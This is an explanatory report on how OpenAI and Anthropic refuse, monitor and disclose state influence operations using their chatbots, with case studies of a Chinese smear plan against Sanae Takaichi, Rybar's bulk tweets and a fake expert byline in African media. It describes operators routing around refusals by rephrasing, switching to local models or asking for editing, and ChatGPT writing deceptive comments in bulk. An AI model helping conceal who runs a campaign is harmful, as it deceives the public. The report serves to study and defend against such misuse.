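# What disclosed takedowns of state influence operations reveal about request-level model safeguards

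## How AI developers refuse requests, monitor accounts and report influence operations

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments ran such operations long before chatbots existed, through planted newspaper stories and front organisations and later through large numbers of fake social media accounts. Since 2024, developers of the best-known chatbots have found people running these operations among their users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was the first to do so, followed by Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Much of what these users ask for is office work, such as writing comments and headlines, translating text, producing small amounts of code and tidying reports for their superiors.

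When a developer finds an influence operation, it bans the accounts involved. This is called a takedown, as is a social media platform's removal of the accounts that post the material. The developer may then publish a threat report describing the misuse it found and stopped. Much of what the public knows about covert influence work on ChatGPT and Claude comes from these reports, and the developer decides which cases to include.

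OpenAI and Anthropic define influence operations differently. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) defines them as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who conceal who they are or what they want. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which concealment is typical but not required. Anthropic's cases include people who used Claude to write for RT and Sputnik, outlets that the Russian state openly owns or funds. The two companies' case counts are therefore not directly comparable.

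"Russian" or "Chinese" in a headline does not always mean the government, and developers' claims about state involvement vary widely in strength. OpenAI tied one of its 2024 cases only to "individuals from Russia". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) went further and connected a user to Chinese law enforcement. Anthropic called an operation in the Central African Republic state-directed, but in another case found no sign that any government directed a French advertising agency with about 70 sham news sites. Developers can ban accounts without showing state involvement, because their rules forbid the deception whoever pays for it.

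### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bars "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and, separately, "foreign or domestic election interference", but does not mention influence operations by name. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. Its section "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity" prohibits fake personas and fake news outlets, and users may not "intentionally conceal the sponsorship of content" meant to influence the public or officials. The same section prohibits building or selling software for such campaigns.

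These particular rules concern whether senders are honest about who they are, which makes them hard to enforce by reading text alone. A Russian citizen does not break them by writing under her own name that Ukraine should surrender, but someone who publishes the same paragraph while posing as "Mike from Ohio" does.

### What happens to a request

A request-level safeguard assesses one request or conversation as it happens. The model itself does part of this work. Developers train it on examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them, so it tends to refuse similar new requests, in whole or in part. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), a case study of accounts that probably originated in China, describes a partial refusal. A user asked ChatGPT to propose a system for watching "key persons" on social media. The model gave about 500 words of general advice on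 storing and managing data, but no ideas on how to collect it for surveillance.

The remaining safeguards are filters. A filter is usually a separate program, often a small model, that scores the user's text before the main model answers, or the answer before the user gets it. It blocks the exchange if the score for a forbidden category is too high. Other restrictions are narrower. OpenAI designed DALL-E 3, its image generator in 2024, to decline requests for images of public figures by name. OpenAI reported that the model refused to make images of European politicians for people working for Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation against Ukraine.

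Anthropic tells its users that hitting one of these blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation". A block applies to a particular piece of text, so the user stays logged in and can rephrase, ask for something smaller, or take the job to another company's model. The last of these seems to have happened after ChatGPT refused to help plan a Chinese operation against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI describes the effect of its refusals as "friction", which seems about right, though its reports describe refusals case by case and give no rate.

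Refusals can also have the unintended effect of exposing an operation, because some operators copy a model's output without reading it. OpenAI found that a Russian network on Telegram had posted refusal messages, revealing that its comments were machine-generated.

### The same request from two people

In an invented example, two people each ask a chatbot for ten short, casual comments saying that a new tariff will raise the price of groceries. One is a volunteer in a local campaign against the tariff. She will pick the two best comments, say one at a town meeting and post the other under her own name. The other person works abroad, paid by a government, and will post all ten from fake accounts, each posing as a different American.

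The two requests have the same wording, and the comments may even be true. The second set of comments is an influence operation because of who asked for it and where the text goes afterwards, and the request includes neither fact.

The volunteer's request is less clearly allowed than it looks, at least on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow a campaigner to brainstorm slogans or draft talking points that a person will deliver, but forbid producing campaign posts and comments at scale. They define campaigning by candidates, parties and ballot measures, so a tariff might fall outside, but OpenAI also bans lobbying. Anthropic used to prohibit campaign material broadly. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to deceptive uses, which should allow the volunteer's request on Claude. Under either company's rules, the answer depends on scale, delivery or honesty,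 which a request for ten comments doesn't reveal.

A developer could have the model refuse both people. The model would then also refuse shopkeepers, students and anyone else with an opinion about tariffs, and the operator could still ask for a translation instead. The developer could also have the model ask users who they are, but a covert operator would lie.

Some requests expose the operator. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), users writing in Russian told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic hint that they were Russian, which is hard to explain innocently when the text will be posted as social media comments. Many requests contain no such sign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts translating, editing code and building a website in a "gray zone", where the same prompt can be harmless or abusive depending on context. The company wrote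 that it therefore concentrates on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

An OpenAI case study from June 2026 describes a real counterpart to the tariff example. The users asked for short comments in bulk, with character limits and a colloquial tone, and for cartoons attacking American tariffs. Almost everything that distinguished them from other users lay outside the content they requested. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Other prompts from the same accounts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, and one user called the social media accounts it ran a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably supported work in line with the Communist Party's interests, but it could not say which institution the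 users belonged to. The case study does not disclose what first drew investigators to them.

### What happens to an account

Account-level monitoring covers what an account does over time and how it connects to other accounts. It can begin when automated systems flag a pattern of use, such as one template repeated hundreds of times, or when another company, a researcher or a journalist sends a tip. For example, Anthropic's own systems detected a Turkish firm's election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, while All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about the operation in the Central African Republic.

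Investigators then look for links, such as a registration detail, server or set of stock instructions that several accounts share. In a 2025 hacking case, OpenAI noted that an email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Anthropic's investigators could connect the French agency's 70 or so news sites to a single Claude account because the sites all ran on the same hosting set-up.

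Investigators then search public platforms for text that matches the model's output, and look for other accounts and websites connected to the accounts that posted it. In its inquiry into the Russian comments on Substack and Telegram, OpenAI started with social media posts and found a sham research institute with its own website, copied academic articles and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. ChatGPT had written none of the website's articles.

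An AI developer such as Anthropic may detect an influence operation while the operators are still choosing targets and drafting material, whereas a social media company usually detects one after its posts are already circulating. Once the material is published, Anthropic can no longer observe the operation directly and depends on public research and data from other firms.

If the evidence holds up, the developer bans the accounts. It also shares indicators with other companies, which are traces such as domain names, account names and internet addresses that help them find the same people on their own services. In some cases it informs the authorities. It also uses what it learned to update its detection systems. The two kinds of safeguard overlap at this point, because a pattern found in one investigation can become an automatic check on later users.

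Account bans are routine. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts from July to December 2025, for violations of every kind. The nine influence operations in the company's September 2026 report are a selection of notable and novel cases, not a representative sample. Recidivism, the return of a banned operator under new accounts, is common enough that Anthropic's policy has a clause against it.

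### The Breakout Scale

Threat reports usually end with a rating of how far the operation spread. The ratings use a six-point scale from Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. Nimmo wanted a measure that outsiders could apply immediately from public evidence, without knowing the operators' goals. Developers have mostly given low ratings, but in October 2026 OpenAI placed an operation in Category Five for the first time, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

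| Category | How far the operation spread | Example | Source of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The tariff comments and cartoons on X | OpenAI |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The French agency's sham news sites | Anthropic |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The sham research institute promoted from Russia (low in the category) | OpenAI |
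| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media | The Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Anthropic |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A Russian front "research center" in Latin America | OpenAI, as reported by Bot Mutiny |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | | |

The developers add their own test of whether the material reached "authentic" audiences, meaning real people outside the operation's own accounts. Even so, an operation's category describes only how far its material spread. It does not show whether anyone changed their mind or what the AI contributed. OpenAI found that some posts from a single AI-generated batch drew tens of thousands of views while others drew almost none, and it attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. An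 operation with access to a radio station, as in the Central African case, starts high on the scale however it writes its scripts.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that want to go viral but less well for those that do not need wide exposure. For example, a forged letter meant for one minister could do its damage in Category One.

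### How the reporting began

OpenAI's first threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), came out on 14 February and described five hacking groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which the company had identified with Microsoft's help. On 30 May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) named five influence operations. Doppelganger and a new network that OpenAI called Bad Grammar, after the quality of its English, were Russian. Spamouflage was Chinese, the International Union of Virtual Media was Iranian, and Zero Zeno was run by STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel. None of the five rose above Category Two. Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, told NPR that the operators had new technology but no better way of getting real people to believe them (Michigan Public, *In a first, OpenAI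 removes influence operations*). By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, counting scams and hacking as well as influence work. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. Its first covered one influence network, and its September 2026 report covers nine. OpenAI now also publishes individual operations as separate case studies.

### Four questions for each case

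A threat report can make a takedown look like a success for every safeguard at once. Four questions help to separate them.

A model has grounds to refuse an operator's request to plan a smear campaign, but very little reason to refuse a request to fix the grammar in a status report.

If a model refused to make one image for an influence operation but wrote a thousand comments for it, the refusal was a small obstacle, and a report that mentioned only the refusal would mislead readers.

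A flagged account, an outside tip or a careless post may first expose an influence operation, and in some reports the developer does not disclose what exposed it.

A ban closes the operators' accounts with one company. They may still have their staff, websites and social media accounts, as well as access to other developers' chatbots and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor their use.

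## China's "cyber special operations": a plan ChatGPT refused

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister later that month. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October the same user asked for help with the wording of a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account and described the case in its February 2026 threat report.

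OpenAI calls the user "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". It does not name the person, the agency or the province, or explain how it made the association, though the user's documents describe public security work from the inside. Some news coverage went further and called the user an official, including Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026) and Lyngaas's CNN story, *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, rejected the claim, telling reporters that she did "not see any basis for this accusation", as Savov reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*.

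### What ChatGPT refused

The user came to ChatGPT with much of the plan already worked out. Operators would post and amplify hostile comments about Takaichi. They would attack her stance on immigration, partly by emailing complaints to Japanese politicians from accounts that posed as foreign residents. They would use fake accounts and co-opted local internet users to stir up anger about the cost of living. Other posts would accuse her of far-right leanings, or focus on American tariffs to distract from Japan's relations with China. The sixth and last element was to spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

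ChatGPT gave no advice on the plan, and the user stopped writing for a while. Jiji Press reported that the user had also asked ChatGPT to post and spread the hostile comments, but OpenAI mentions only a request for help with planning.

A request-level safeguard could easily recognise the prompt about Takaichi without other information, because the prompt included the target, the purpose and the fake foreign residents. An honest campaigner, by contrast, could have asked for the ten tariff comments in the earlier example.

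It is harder to establish what the operators lost when ChatGPT refused. The user wanted help designing and refining a plan that already existed in outline. The later status report covered five of the plan's six elements, omitting only Inner Mongolia, for reasons OpenAI does not give. The operators therefore went without ChatGPT's improvements to a draft that they later followed fairly closely.

### What ChatGPT supplied

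The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", their term for covert influence operations against critics and adversaries at home and abroad. OpenAI reports no refusals of these requests and found no sign that its models had produced the public posts it later traced. On that evidence, ChatGPT improved the writing in the operators' reports but produced nothing that Japanese voters would have seen.

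Other Chinese operators have used ChatGPT for the same task. Those described in OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) used it to generate social media posts in bulk and to draft internal performance reviews. The people behind the tariff comments of 2026 used it to edit their work reports.

Users reveal more when they ask a model to edit text than when they ask it to write something new. A user who wants ten hostile comments has to supply only the topic and the tone, while one who wants a status report edited has to paste in the report. Its readers, presumably the user's superiors, would expect it to cover targets, methods, staffing and results. The user thus disclosed the operation's hashtags, a description of one of its websites and the operation's own count of lost accounts. Lyngaas compares this use of ChatGPT to keeping a diary.

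ChatGPT could perhaps have refused the editing too, since the text openly described harassment and forgery. But editing, like translation, seems to fall in OpenAI's "gray zone," and a human rights researcher with a leaked copy might ask for the same help with the same pages. OpenAI does not explain why the model edited the text.

A stricter model might have left investigators with less evidence. They got only one prompt from the planning request but a series of internal documents from the editing requests. If ChatGPT had refused to edit the first status report, the user might have taken the rest elsewhere.

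OpenAI does not disclose how it found the account. The refusal may have triggered a review, or OpenAI may have found the account in an unrelated way. Investigators were checking public posts by 28 November 2025, about six weeks after the refusal. The threat report gives no date for the ban, so it is unclear how long the user kept access after asking for the smear plan.

### The scale described in the user's text

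Almost everything known about the size of the effort comes from the user. In one status report, the user claimed that 300 operators in their province worked on influence operations, and in other updates they mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. OpenAI inferred from this that China employs at least hundreds of people on such work. The user also described thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics. By the user's count, the operations had made millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands across more than 300 foreign platforms.

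The claims about AI also come from the user, who described using it to monitor and profile people, translate, create content and write internal documents, mostly with open-weight models on local machines. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and "experimented" may mean that the teams used the models very little.

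Takaichi was an unusual target. The status reports dealt especially with Chinese dissidents and other critics of the Communist Party. The user described harassing Li Ying, who runs the X account "Teacher Li is not your teacher", and attacking Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group. ChatGPT later refused to insult Li for another set of Chinese accounts, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

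Some tactics used X's own rules against its users. According to the user, operators posted abuse at the dissident Hui Bo to provoke him into arguing back, then filed thousands of complaints to X about his replies. They also created dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for him would find the fakes. They claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments against a pro-Taiwan account on X, and to have sent its owner terrorist images by direct message.

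Other tactics took place offline. The user described plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if the posters were authentic. In the United States, operators supposedly posed as immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. The user also quoted a security official on an attempt to use forged US county court documents to get a platform to remove an account. The official noted that nobody had completed it.

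Status reports are a poor source for staffing and results, because their authors have reason to make the work look large and successful. But these reports include some unflattering figures. The user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, under 0.3%, drew over 300 shares or comments. Someone trying to exaggerate the unit's success would probably have left that out.

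Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued in OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that the case should shift attention from engagement to "institutional capacity", meaning the standing teams and routines behind the posts. She may well be right about China's security services, but her argument relies on staff numbers that nobody outside has checked, whereas anyone can look up view counts. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, written from the dissidents' side, already treats the 300 operators as documented. It is more useful on the harassment, which it says overseas dissidents "have experienced for years".

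### Matching the text to public posts

OpenAI's investigators searched the public internet for traces of what the user described. Their best match was the Takaichi campaign. The user had written that the operation launched hashtags including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". The phrase is rare enough to search for, and investigators found a small number of uses on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, from late October 2025 onwards. It accompanied memes that used two themes from the plan, tying Takaichi to the far right and complaining about the effect of American tariffs on Japanese agriculture.

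The dates also fit, since the accounts' creation dates clustered around late October. One YouTube channel was created on 27 October, and a Pixiv account made all its posts that day. Four of the Pixiv account's five cartoons were labelled as AI-generated, though apparently they were not made with OpenAI's models.

In November, a more idiomatic version of the hashtag appeared with the same memes. The YouTube channel used both hashtags under versions of the same video, which suggested to OpenAI that the same operators had corrected their Japanese.

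This match is stronger than the others because the user laid out the themes in mid-October, before most of the accounts existed, and so can't simply have read about the campaign online and taken credit for it. That possibility is harder to rule out for older operations. For example, the user described faking the death of the dissident Jie Lijian with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, had reported on such a hoax in October 2023. The user's description of the hoax was accurate, but someone who had only read the coverage could have written it.

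| What the user described | What OpenAI found | How much the match supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtags against Takaichi | The same rare phrase on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, with memes on two of the plan's themes | Strong: the plan came before the posts |
| A "pro-Japan exhibition hall" website exposing over 20 dissidents | revealscum[.]com, with that phrase as its logo | Strong on the site's identity, weaker on who ran it |
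| A fake death for Jie Lijian | An X account posing as his funeral committee, and press coverage of the hoax | Moderate: the hoax was already public |
| False complaints and lookalike accounts against Hui Bo | A restriction on his X account, and fakes above it in search results | Moderate: the complaints themselves are not visible |
| Fake dissidents on Bluesky | Five Hui Bo lookalikes, all created on 5 December 2024 | Moderate |
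| 300 operators in one province | No outside evidence | Rests on the user's text |
| Local use of DeepSeek and Qwen | No outside evidence | Rests on the user's text |
| Operators posing as US immigration officials | No outside evidence | Rests on the user's text |

A website the user described also links them to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation that OpenAI had caught using ChatGPT in 2024. According to the user, the site published sensitive personal information about dissidents to put psychological pressure on them. OpenAI recognised the site's unusual name from revealscum[.]com, which it had exposed as part of Spamouflage in May 2024. Meta had attributed Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement in August 2023.

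This supports OpenAI's description of the user, because two companies working from different data pointed to the same part of the Chinese state. But OpenAI knew of Meta's finding when it wrote its own, so the support is not fully independent. The website also ties the user to Spamouflage only if the user's unit ran the site.

One X account connects the Takaichi posts to the harassment of dissidents. On 19 November it posted five tweets with the hashtag. Its only earlier activity was in January 2025, when it sent nine replies to a tweet in which Li Ying had quoted a Safeguard Defenders study. The replies insulted Li and Safeguard Defenders and called them foreign spies. This is only one account, but it fits the user's description of one apparatus pursuing both kinds of target.

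### How far the campaign spread

Hardly anyone seems to have seen the campaign against Takaichi. As of 28 November, no video on the YouTube channel had more than four views. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically drew no likes, shares or comments, and the most-viewed meme OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI did not rate the campaign on the Breakout Scale, although it rated two Russian operations in the same report.

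These figures probably omit part of the campaign. According to the user's assessment, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. Investigators who searched in November could see only what was left. The removed accounts might have drawn larger audiences than those that remained, though they had only a few days to do so.

The harassment of dissidents may have done more damage with less publicity, because an abusive direct message only has to reach its target. The user claimed that some targets had lost followers, become less active or given up, and OpenAI warned against taking such claims lightly. It also found that Li, Hui and the pro-Taiwan account were still active on X on 30 November.

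### Whether the refusal made a difference

The refusal arguably failed, because the campaign ChatGPT had declined to help with started within about two weeks, along much the same lines. OpenAI reports no sign that the refusal changed the operators' choice of target or themes, apart from the missing element on Inner Mongolia.

But that standard would make almost any refusal a failure. ChatGPT can withhold its own help, as it did here, but it cannot stop a team that has its own staff, accounts and possibly other models. An engineer who declines to design a weapon has not failed because somebody else builds it, although the refusal may not have made anyone safer.

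ChatGPT's refusal probably doesn't explain why the campaign stayed small, since new accounts with no followers would probably have done badly even with a better plan. By the user's own count, fewer than 150 of the unit's 50,000 or so posts on Western platforms had drawn a sizeable response, so near-silence was the normal result of its work. Follower count also seemed to matter in the Russian operation's AI-generated batch mentioned earlier. OpenAI reported that one tweet drew over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another drew 57 views from an account with 827.

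Later campaigns against Takaichi offer a rough comparison. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, describes a network of more than 330 accounts in *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026). The network was active between December 2025 and February 2026, and FDD judged it very likely Chinese and similar to Spamouflage in its methods. One cluster of accounts portrayed Takaichi as corrupt and militaristic around the election of 8 February, which she won in a landslide.

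Most of the network's accounts had little engagement. Reuters counted 35 accounts on X and nine Tumblr channels in the cluster on Takaichi, and cited a tweet with two likes but more than 1,000 views. That view count is small, but it is about ten times the best figure OpenAI found on Pixiv.

This evidence doesn't show that ChatGPT's refusal caused the difference. The tweet is one example picked by a news agency, it appeared around an election, and the FDD network included accounts used to push posts into other people's feeds. FDD does not link the network to OpenAI's user or establish which AI tools the network's operators had.

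Other researchers found more accounts around the same election. Asia Business Daily reported an analysis by the newspaper Nikkei of roughly 400 accounts linked to China, at least 76% of them created after December 2025. Its article *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election* reported a separate finding of about 3,000 accounts created between 19 and 24 January. Most of these accounts are too new to have taken part in the October campaign, and neither group has a known link to OpenAI's user. Still, the findings suggest that one refusal in October did little to reduce the total volume of hostile posts about Takaichi.

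Platforms could help explain why the campaign stayed small by publishing how many people saw the removed accounts before removal. If those accounts were also ignored, the lack of an audience explains the campaign's size. If they were gaining readers, the removals probably did more to contain it than ChatGPT's refusal did. Investigators could also estimate how much the refusal delayed the launch by comparing it with campaigns by the same unit that met no refusal. The delay may have been a week or more if the unit usually went from draft to first post in two days, but there was almost no delay if it usually took two weeks.

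It is also unclear whether another model took over the planning. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that the campaign went ahead "likely using locally hosted Chinese AI models", and attributed this to OpenAI. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* drew a similar inference. OpenAI is more cautious in the threat report, where it writes that the campaign seems to have run without its own model and, separately, that the user's updates mentioned local models in general. If a local copy of DeepSeek quickly finished the plan, the refusal only caused a short delay. If the operators finished it by hand, ChatGPT denied them some help, though they may not have needed much because they already had a six-part draft.

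## Posts and articles written in bulk for Russian and Chinese operations

ChatGPT edited paperwork for the campaign against Takaichi but, as far as OpenAI could tell, wrote none of the posts. In four other operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026, two Russian and two Chinese, the operators used the model mainly to write and translate, and they published much of the output. OpenAI reports a few refusals in the Chinese cases and none in the Russian ones.

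### Seven tweets from one prompt

"Fish Food" is OpenAI's nickname for a set of ChatGPT accounts that supplied text to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X whose name means "fisherman". The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa* calls Rybar a pro-Kremlin media outlet. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI linked the accounts to Rybar and thought at least some probably originated in Russia, but did not link them to any government body.

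The users usually wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English or Spanish. Some of the output appeared openly under Rybar's name. The covert output was batches of short English comments, many of which OpenAI found word for word on X and Telegram accounts that did not declare a connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not confirm how the comments got there, but Rybar may control the accounts or supply their owners with text.

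One of these batches, already mentioned for its uneven view counts, allows a rough estimate of how much the text itself mattered. The main user asked for tweets about Ukraine, and ChatGPT wrote seven in response to a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. They all went up within about half a day, Nimmo said in a discussion that OpenAI (2026) published in June. The most-viewed and least-viewed of the six compare as follows:

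| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 | About 2,600 |
| Followers of the account | Over 600,000 | 827 | About 725 |
| Views per 100 followers | About 25 | About 7 | About 3.6 |

If views rose in proportion to followers, the tweet on the larger account would have drawn about 41,000 views. It drew over 150,000, about 3.6 times as many. Some of the difference might be due to better wording, timing, reposts by other popular accounts, or X's recommendation system, which also shows posts to people who do not follow the account.

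The figures support OpenAI's point about followers, but they cover only the two extremes of the six. They cannot show what AI authorship contributed, because ChatGPT wrote both tweets. A better test would compare these with tweets from the same accounts that OpenAI's models did not write. The accounts also posted material from other sources, so such tweets seem to exist, but OpenAI gives no view counts for them.

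The model probably helped most by saving labour and by making one author look like several. A person writing prompts in Russian got seven English versions of an opinion at once, each different enough to pass as a different person's. In another batch, four comments appeared in four Telegram channels, and two of them quoted the other two. Readers would have seen people responding to one another, but all four comments came from the same ChatGPT account.

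In August 2025 the user also pasted one of the network's own articles into ChatGPT and asked for comments on it. The article accused Germany of building up influence in Moldova and came from REST Media, an outlet that researchers have linked to Rybar. Three of the comments then appeared in three Telegram channels, each with a link to the article.

### Proposals for interference in Africa

The same user wanted help with Rybar's business plans. One prompt asked for an English translation of a list of services Rybar could offer unnamed clients. These included running X and Telegram accounts, setting up a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, placing paid articles in French-language media and providing a network of accounts to amplify the results. Another prompt asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked to OpenAI like an election interference team. The proposal included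 local agents and large public events.

Other prompts concerned an information campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo and the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon. The user also sketched a campaign for Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. That figure comes from a sales pitch, and OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals, so it is unclear whether any client paid.

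OpenAI mentions no refusal of any of these requests. This is unsurprising for the tweets, since any political blogger might ask for seven versions of a tweet about Ukraine. A refusal seems more likely for the election proposal, because its text seems to have revealed its purpose, as the plan against Takaichi did. But OpenAI does not say how ChatGPT responded to the proposal. If ChatGPT did edit it, it may have done so because the user wanted better wording rather than new ideas. ChatGPT had likewise edited reports on the Takaichi campaign after refusing to help plan it.

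OpenAI rated Fish Food at the top end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale because the material spread widely on social media but no mainstream news outlet picked it up. The company does not disclose what first exposed the accounts.

### The articles of Dr Manuel Godsin

Rybar already had a large audience, but the people behind another operation, which OpenAI calls "No Bell", had to rely on newspapers' readers. Their Facebook Pages, which posed as news outlets in countries such as Kenya and Ghana, did badly. One had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none. The operators did much better with long opinion articles, many under the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin.

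Godsin supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI searched the university library and Norway's national research database and found no trace of him. His photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. He was also supposed to have a master's degree from the University of Oslo, but the university told investigators at Code for Africa, a data journalism organisation, that it had no record of him and did not offer the degree.

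OpenAI found Godsin's byline on 53 articles. Code for Africa confirmed 42 of them, which had appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries, according to Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026). Forty-five of the 77 placements were on platforms associated with one South African company, Independent Media. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, had also published Godsin's articles and removed them after Code for Africa contacted it. ADF Magazine gives slightly lower totals of 38 articles and 73 placements.

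Microsoft's news portal, MSN, carried at least nine of the articles, which it had received from Independent Media. One claimed that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. The *Sunday Independent* published it on 25 September 2025 and retracted it eight days later, but a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers had a video making the same claim.

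OpenAI put No Bell at the low end of Category Four because its articles appeared in mainstream media. That is one category above Fish Food, although nobody has shown that more people read Godsin's articles than saw Rybar's tweets. But a newspaper gives a claim some authority that a tweet from an unknown account lacks.

It is hard to tell how much ChatGPT contributed to this success. Fluent English may matter more in an opinion article than in a tweet, because the article has to get past an editor. But 13 of the 27 websites had appeared in earlier investigations of foreign information manipulation, and their editors may have needed little persuading. *The South African*, a news site, had labelled its Godsin article as partner content, and after the exposure it promised tighter control over "paid content". Some of the placements may therefore have depended on payment as well as the quality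 of the writing.

The method also predates ChatGPT. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* traces fake experts and invented reporters serving Russian interests in African media back to at least 2021. No Bell's operator still had a human supervisor. The operator sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions with detailed feedback on the drafts, which they attributed to their manager. ChatGPT probably replaced some of the writing and translation in an established practice. OpenAI does not disclose how many of the 53 Godsin articles ChatGPT wrote.

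Most of the requests OpenAI describes were ordinary, and it reports no refusals. ChatGPT wrote articles about arms exports, court cases and the war in Ukraine, which an honest columnist might also request. The operation got its name from an article arguing that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team, but many commentators also write to annoy politicians. The articles were deceptive because their author was invented, and the operators could add that author after ChatGPT had written the text.

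OpenAI found the account by investigating a tip from Meta, which had found a network that originated in Russia and targeted sub-Saharan Africa. Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages. OpenAI's investigation of Stop News, an earlier Russian operation, also started from Meta's findings, according to an OpenAI case study (2024). OpenAI does not state whether its own systems had flagged the account ghostwriting for Godsin before the tip. It banned that one ChatGPT account, but the user had also worked with images from Google's Gemini, so the ban did not remove all of the operators' AI tools.

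The link to the Russian state is plausible but unproven. OpenAI wrote only that the account "likely originated in Russia", and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) refers to "a Russian network". Code for Africa noticed that several Godsin articles came out within days of reports on the same subjects by African Initiative, a Moscow news agency funded by the Russian state. This overlap could reflect coordination, but it could also come from a writer looking for topics on the agency's website.

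### Comments and cartoons about American data centres

The two Chinese operations produced shorter texts and reached far fewer people. OpenAI described both in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), calling them "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". The tariff comments discussed earlier came from "Tech and Tariffs".

The Data Center Bandwagon accounts asked for comments and comic strips claiming that AI data centres were making electricity more expensive for American families. Some dealt with capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The users had taken this topic from a genuine regional newspaper. Accounts posing as Americans posted the results on X, next to links to real news stories.

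Much of this material was at least arguably true. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI described the accounts as "claiming" that prices had risen, although Bloomberg had found rises of up to 267% in areas near data centres. A safeguard that checked facts would probably not have stopped the comments.

OpenAI thinks the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. It has not named the company or claimed that any of those governments ordered the posts about data centres. Some coverage was less careful, such as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement*, which refers to "state-backed Chinese hackers" although OpenAI described no hacking. OpenAI could not identify an institution behind Tech and Tariffs.

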